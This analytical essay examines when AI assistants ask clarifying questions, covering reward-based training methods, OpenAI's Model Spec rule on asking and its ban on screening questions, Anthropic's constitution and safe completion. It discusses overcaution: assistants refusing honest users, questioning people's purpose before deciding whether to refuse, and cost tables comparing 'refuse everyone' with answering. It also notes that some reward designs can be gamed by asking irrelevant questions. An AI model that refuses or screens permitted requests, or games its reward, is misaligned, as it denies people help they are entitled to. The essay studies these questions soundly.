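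Simulated users know what they want and stay to the end, so a model trained with them gets no practice with people who are unsure or who leave early. The model may also adapt to one simulator's habits. The STaR-GATE model reached a 72% win rate, but its win rate peaked at 65% and 62% when other language models played the user. CollabLLM's penalty for length partly makes up for these problems, but somebody has to decide how large the penalty should be.

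Finally, some methods reward the question itself rather than its effect on the answer. IntentRL rewards wording that resembles a hidden detail, whether or not the report improves, and CLAIM rewards agreement with its own training data. A model could do well on either by asking about facts that make no difference to the answer. But rewarding only the final answer doesn't show which question helped, so *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* uses separate rewards for deciding to ask and for asking a good question.

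### Preferences and wording, but not poison

None of these methods specifically trains a model to handle requests whose unstated purpose makes the usual answer harmful. Zhang and colleagues used ambiguous trivia questions, STaR-GATE and CollabLLM dealt with personal preferences and the details of a task, and IntentRL dealt with the scope of a report. CLAIM covers missing details of all kinds, which can include a purpose, but it doesn't account for how bad a wrong guess would be.

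*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) comes closest to training a model to ask what a request is for. Zhao and colleagues removed facts from medical and maths problems and trained a small model to ask for them. In one example, a request to diagnose a patient from a heart trace leaves out that the patient is 65 and has diabetes. The model gets a reward of 0.8 for a question that covers at least one missing fact, 1.0 for one that covers them all, and −2 for answering too early. Zhao and colleagues report more accurate answers, including on subjects the model hadn't trained on.

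But the missing facts are about the patient, and the purpose of the request is already clear. A wrong diagnosis loses one point, the same as a wrong sum. The model earns the top reward for asking about every missing fact in one turn, which encourages it to send the user a questionnaire. IntentRL's reward discourages this.

In the glycerine example, Zhang and colleagues' scoring counts poisoning the person with the cake as one dissatisfied user out of ten. If only one person in a thousand were asking about food, a question would raise the score by 0.001, and even a tiny penalty for asking would teach the model to name ethylene glycol straight away. To teach it to ask, developers would need to include the rare, dangerous purpose in the practice requests and penalize poisoning someone thousands of times more heavily than asking a question. REVOIR needs no training, but it would still need the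 same penalty for poisoning.

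## What developers tell their models, and the rule against screening questions

A developer that wants its model to treat a poisoning as far worse than a needless question has to tell the model so. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec and Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution, which both describe how the companies' models should behave. The first Model Spec came out in May 2024, and OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among its default behaviours. In the edition of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) explained in detail when a question is necessary and banned one kind of question.

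### OpenAI's rule on asking

Under the 2025 rule, the assistant weighs how bad a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of asking, as in the value-of-information rule but without assigning numbers. The assistant should first look for the missing fact in the conversation, the user's files or the web. If still unsure, it can ask, state an assumption, make a cautious guess, or explain how more information would improve the answer. It should usually make an attempt and mention what else would help, unless the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious or the task is too unclear to start.

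OpenAI illustrates the rule with sample replies, some of which it marks as violations.

| Request | Acceptable reply | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | List those in Rochester, New York, and invite a correction | Ask whether the user means New York or Minnesota |
| A Valentine's card for the user's husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories | Write a generic card |
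| What a pill is for, with a blurry photo of the bottle | Ask for the name of the medicine | Guess ibuprofen, or say only "I can't answer that" |
| The roster of the Giants | Ask which team, or use a memory that the user follows San Francisco | Pick San Francisco with nothing to go on |

A wrong guess about Rochester does little harm, because the user will notice it and can correct it in a few words. Guessing wrong about the pill could be dangerous, and the user can't notice the mistake, since they don't know what the pill is. A bad draft of the card harms nobody, but the assistant can't guess a couple's memories, and a draft without them is hardly worth reading.

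The Rochester and Giants cases differ only slightly. The reply that OpenAI marks as a violation names the San Francisco Giants, so a New York fan would see the mistake at once, and the reply lacks only an invitation to correct it.

None of these questions is about purpose, but the assistant does ask about purpose in an example about privacy. A user requests the personal phone number of Toronto's mayor. The assistant declines, then offers to help the user contact the mayor through official channels if they explain why they want to. The assistant wouldn't give out the private number for any purpose, so the user has nothing to gain by lying about theirs.

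For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the assistant to settle the important uncertainties at the start. For example, before booking a business trip to London, the assistant lists its plan, including a $4,000 budget and an assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks once for corrections. OpenAI warns that asking people to confirm trivial steps could get them into the habit of approving everything.

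The rule on asking is a "guideline", the weakest of the Spec's five levels of authority. Developers and users can override a guideline implicitly. For example, a developer who wants only translated code has ruled out questions, so the assistant should choose a runtime environment itself and note the choice in a comment.

In a separate section, OpenAI tells the assistant to assume that users have the goals of an average, reasonable person, partly to avoid trivial questions. That assumption works for the question about colleges but less well for the one about bromide. The man who replaced his table salt with bromide had a fairly ordinary goal, to eat something healthier, but he didn't know that bromide is poisonous. An assistant can assume that users have good goals without assuming that they know which substances are poisonous.

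### The October 2026 edition

OpenAI rewrote the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because more capable models have to use judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes the first value as understanding what people want instead of following their instructions word for word.

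The new edition's section on context repeats the rule on asking in a similar form. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive. An agent that pays a user's bills automatically should keep doing so, but it should check first if a payee's bank details change.

Much of the section concerns memories, which an assistant can sometimes use instead of asking a question. The model should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. An inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. If a user who often asks for low-sodium recipes asks about salt for a water softener, the assistant should ignore the earlier recipe requests. It also has to consider who will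 read the answer. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes a user who wants to write to colleagues about a change of restaurant and has told ChatGPT elsewhere that she is pregnant. The message shouldn't mention the pregnancy.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). In his summary of the new text, a model faced with an ambiguous request should cover all the possibilities if it can, and otherwise ask or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with a user who might regret the request, for example before sending an angry email. But OpenAI doesn't want a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For the man with bromism, that would mean telling him why his body needs chloride and leaving the decision to him. His belief that he should avoid chloride was a false premise, and according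 to OpenAI's release notes, the company had already clarified in August how models should handle those.

Mowshowitz considers the new edition close to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so neither a model nor a reader learns what to do in a difficult case. He also regrets that OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from the top level of authority to the user level, where a user can switch it off. In the 2025 edition, that rule was one of the main reasons for an agent to stop and check before doing something it couldn't undo.

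### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. It relies more on Claude's judgement than the Model Spec does, and less on rules and worked examples. Mowshowitz describes the contrast as one between character and rules of action.

Anthropic asks Claude to look for the immediate desire, final goal and background standards behind a request. The immediate desire is the particular result the person wants, read neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, but someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new arguments. The final goal is the reason for the request. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices. Background standards are requirements too obvious to state,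 such as staying in the programming language the person is using. Claude shouldn't go too far in guessing what people "really" want, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

These categories fit the salt case well. The man's immediate desire was a substitute for chloride, and his final goal was presumably better health. His background standard was that the substitute be safe to eat, which a cook wouldn't think to state. But a chemist who sends the same words has no such standard, so an assistant can't assume it applies without information about the request's purpose.

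Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message in that setting and choose the response that would be the best policy for all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would use the answer to hurt people. Claude can help with other requests even if most of the senders mean harm, because they could do little damage with the answer.

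This is the expected-loss calculation from the salt example, with a crowd of senders instead of a list of purposes. Anthropic devised the exercise with malicious people in mind, but it works equally well for people who might hurt themselves by mistake. A policy of answering "bromide" with no warning serves most people who ask what can replace chloride, but it endangers the few who are asking about their diet. Like REVOIR, the exercise fails if the imagined senders don't include anyone who wants to eat the bromide.

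### The ban on screening questions

A screening question is one the assistant asks about a request's purpose to decide whether to refuse. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI wrote that the assistant "should never ask the user to clarify their intent" for that reason.

Its example involves two users who ask about a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The first wants help building the bomb and asks for its volume to be sure of buying enough explosives. The assistant should refuse, and shouldn't add that an ordinary sphere of that size has a volume of 4π/3 cubic metres. The second user asks only for the bomb's volume. The assistant should give the answer, about 4.19 cubic metres, with a short note about safety. Refusing the second user or asking whether they intend to build the bomb is a violation.

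The ban on screening questions works because other rules already determine whether the assistant should help. If the user has stated an illicit purpose, the assistant refuses, even if it would have given the same information to someone else. If the information is too dangerous, such as a precise recipe for methamphetamine, it refuses whatever the purpose. In every other case it assumes good intentions and helps. Someone who types "legal insider trading" gets an explanation of how company insiders may lawfully trade, and a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods gets a list without detailed instructions. OpenAI accepts that a thief could send the shopkeeper's message. It treats that as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and can take action against the account.

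Unlike the rule on asking, the ban belongs to a section with "root" authority, the highest level, so developers can't lift it. Read literally, it would stop a company from building a sales assistant that asks customers why they want a chemical before deciding whether to help.

It is unclear whether the ban remains in the October 2026 edition. KIberblick, Constantin and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describe what OpenAI added and removed but don't mention the ban. It is therefore best treated as a 2025 rule, though the dispute about it applies to any assistant.

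### How much a screening question can achieve

The main argument for the ban is that an assistant can't check what people tell it. A person who wants to build a bomb can answer "no, it's for a geometry class". If everyone gives the innocent answer, the question doesn't help the assistant decide. OpenAI reasons this way in an example where a father of two asks the assistant to change his mind about a political candidate. The assistant may offer general arguments but not persuasion tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get tailored persuasion by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

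Some people who mean harm do admit it when asked, though, and how many do makes a great difference. In another invented example, 100,000 honest people and ten people who mean harm send the same request. One unit is again the effort of answering a question, and refusing an honest person does 20 units of harm. If the assistant asks what the request is for, only one of the ten admits to a bad purpose.

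| Harm done by each person who succeeds | Answer everyone | Ask, and refuse the one who admits it | Refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 500,000 | 550,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 150,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,450,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 3,000,000 | 2,800,000 | 2,000,000 |

Asking has the lowest total only if the harm is between 100,000 and about 211,000 units, and it never lowers the total by more than 5%. Below that range the assistant should answer without asking, and above it the assistant should refuse everyone, because nine of the ten dangerous people would get through the screening. If five of the ten admitted their purpose, asking would be best for any harm between 20,000 and 380,000 units. The case for screening depends heavily on how many dangerous people are honest or careless enough to admit their purpose.

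Even someone who admits a bad purpose may soon get around a screening question. He can open a new chat, send the same request and give a more acceptable answer, now that he knows what the assistant is worried about.

Replying can also be harder for an honest person than the sums allow, since they count only the few seconds it takes. Librarians avoid asking "why" because it sounds like a demand for justification, and the question really is such a demand when it comes from a machine that may then refuse to help. Someone with a private reason, such as an illness or a violent partner, has to reveal it, invent something or leave. An honest reply can also sound terrible. For example, a novelist who needs the information for a fictional murder might say only that it is for a murder.

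Screening also requires someone to decide which purposes are good enough. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* rejects a broader version of this, on the grounds that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

### The case for asking anyway

People who lie to get help take on some of the responsibility for what follows. Anthropic makes this point in the constitution, and says that Claude has behaved reasonably if it did its best with a sensible reading of what it was told, even if the context was false. A direct question makes the lie more deliberate and leaves a record of it. This is a good argument about blame, but shifting blame doesn't protect the victim. Responsibility also shifts when a user volunteers a false purpose, as the thief posing as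 a shopkeeper does, so the assistant doesn't have to ask in order to shift it.

A stronger objection is that some purposes change what is safe to say. Anthropic's constitution gives the example of someone who asks about the maximum dose of a medicine. Claude may say more if it has good evidence that the person is a doctor, while remembering that people sometimes pose as doctors to get around its limits. A user's unverified claim is weak evidence, but it can be enough when the information is only mildly risky. The setting is often better evidence. If a hospital tells the assistant that its users are clinicians, the assistant doesn't need to ask them.

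Human professionals also question odd requests, and most people would think less of a pharmacist who made a sale without doing so. But lying to a pharmacist is harder than lying to an AI assistant, because the customer has to do it face to face and can't come back ten seconds later as somebody new. The pharmacist can also consider the customer's manner and perhaps a record of earlier purchases. Most of the questions on the WWHAM list are there to protect the person who will take the medicine, so they are a better precedent for asking in order to help than for screening.

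Some cases are hard to classify. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The assistant should express concern and suggest a crisis line. Naming a hardware store as well counts as a violation. A friend would probably ask whether the person was thinking of suicide. Read literally, the ban on screening questions could cover this one, because the answer would affect whether to name a shop. But the friend would be asking to help, and a person in that state may well want somebody to ask. The ban is easier to defend if it covers only questions whose sole use is to decide between helping and refusing.

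The bomb example doesn't test any of this, because the formula for the volume of a sphere is in school textbooks and screening would protect nobody. Mowshowitz's complaint about the 2026 examples applies here too. A harder example would be a question that many people need answered but whose answer could help someone do serious harm.

### The same words with two aims

An assistant that responds to the chloride question with "Is this for food or for a chemistry experiment?" might be trying to help or might be screening. It is trying to help if it will then help either the cook to season dinner or the chemist to run a reaction, but it is screening if it will answer the chemist and turn the cook away.

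Screening would be a bad way to protect the cook, because it would give people a reason to lie that they wouldn't have if the assistant helped either way. A man who had decided to give up chloride, and was refused when he said his question was about food, could say it was about chemistry instead and get the name of a chemical he meant to eat. The reply would also leave out any advice about diet, because he had just said the question wasn't about that.

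Suppose one sender in a million wants to put bromide in somebody else's food. That person will say "chemistry" however kindly the assistant asks, and will get the same list as the chemist. The argument that liars can pass a screening question is therefore right about the poisoner, but it isn't a reason to avoid asking the dieter, who would be glad of the warning. To stop the poisoner, the assistant has to limit what it tells everyone.

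### Judging the reply instead of the person

An assistant has less need to know who is asking if its reply would be safe to give anyone. Developers used to train models mainly to judge the request, complying if it seemed harmless and refusing if it didn't. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a different method, called safe completion. It trains the model to make its reply as helpful as possible within the limits of the safety rules, so the model no longer has to decide whether the user is good or bad before replying.

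The 2025 Spec applies the same idea to information with both harmful and legitimate uses. OpenAI tells the assistant to give neutral facts without detailed steps or calculations that would make harm easier. It can describe methamphetamine, its components and its dangers in general terms, but not the quantities or temperatures for making it. If a user asks for the steps to build a remotely detonated bomb, the assistant refuses to give them but outlines how engineers approach remote activation in safe fields such as robotics. A student and a criminal would get the same reply, so the assistant would learn nothing useful by asking which one the user is.

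The idea also works when the risk is an accident. In OpenAI's sample reply to a user who points at a chainsaw on a video call and asks how to use it, the assistant says it assumes the user is new to chainsaws and recommends professional guidance. An experienced user can correct the assumption, and the advice makes a beginner safer.

Suppose someone asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. This could be a careful patient, a parent whose child has got into the medicine cupboard, or a person thinking of an overdose. The assistant can tell all three that they shouldn't exceed the dose on the label, that an overdose may cause no symptoms at first, and that anyone who has taken too much needs medical help immediately. It can then ask whether anyone has already taken some. That question could save a life, and the assistant would keep helping whatever the answer was.

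This approach disadvantages people with good reasons for asking. A toxicologist may need the exact figures that the reply leaves out, and saying so won't help if the assistant gives everyone the same answer. Where the information is truly dangerous, withholding it is probably still right, because anyone could repeat a claim that worked for the toxicologist.

Safe completion also has a gap that matters for the salt case. Safety rules of this kind mostly concern replies that would help someone do harm, and the word "bromide" would give such a person little help. The reply is true, legal and harmless to a chemist. To catch the problem, whoever scores the reply would have to consider what an innocent reader might do with it, such as season food with bromide.

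### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI said of both the 2025 and the 2026 editions of its Model Spec that its models don't yet fully reflect them. In March 2026, it published *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which measured how well its models followed an earlier edition. The evaluation divided the Spec into 225 specific points and tested models on them with 596 short conversations. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7.

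GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, o3 in 80%, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Some of the improvement is expected, because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it matters in real use.

They give no separate score for asking questions or for the ban on screening. Such a score would mean little, because the test averages fewer than three conversations per point. The test covers only text, so it omits the blurry pill bottle. It also omits agents, whose wrong assumptions can be hardest to undo. The conversations are simple and everyday, but an assistant is most likely to screen people when a request looks suspicious.

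Outside evidence suggests that writing a rule down has little effect by itself. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta gave four models 400 prompts that were underspecified, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. The models gave substantive answers to between 58.0% and 98.8% of them, and an instruction to seek clarification lowered the rate for only one model, GPT-4.1-mini. This result may not apply to the Spec, because the study used a brief instruction in a prompt, whereas OpenAI trains its models on the Spec's principles.

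A test of the ban would need at least two turns, because a grader who sees only the question can't tell why the assistant asked it. Researchers could collect questions about purpose that a model asks unprompted, and have the user reply, "I'd rather not say." If the question was meant to improve the answer, the model would then give a more general answer or cover several possibilities. If the model refused a request that it would have fulfilled for anyone who named an innocent purpose, it was a screening question.
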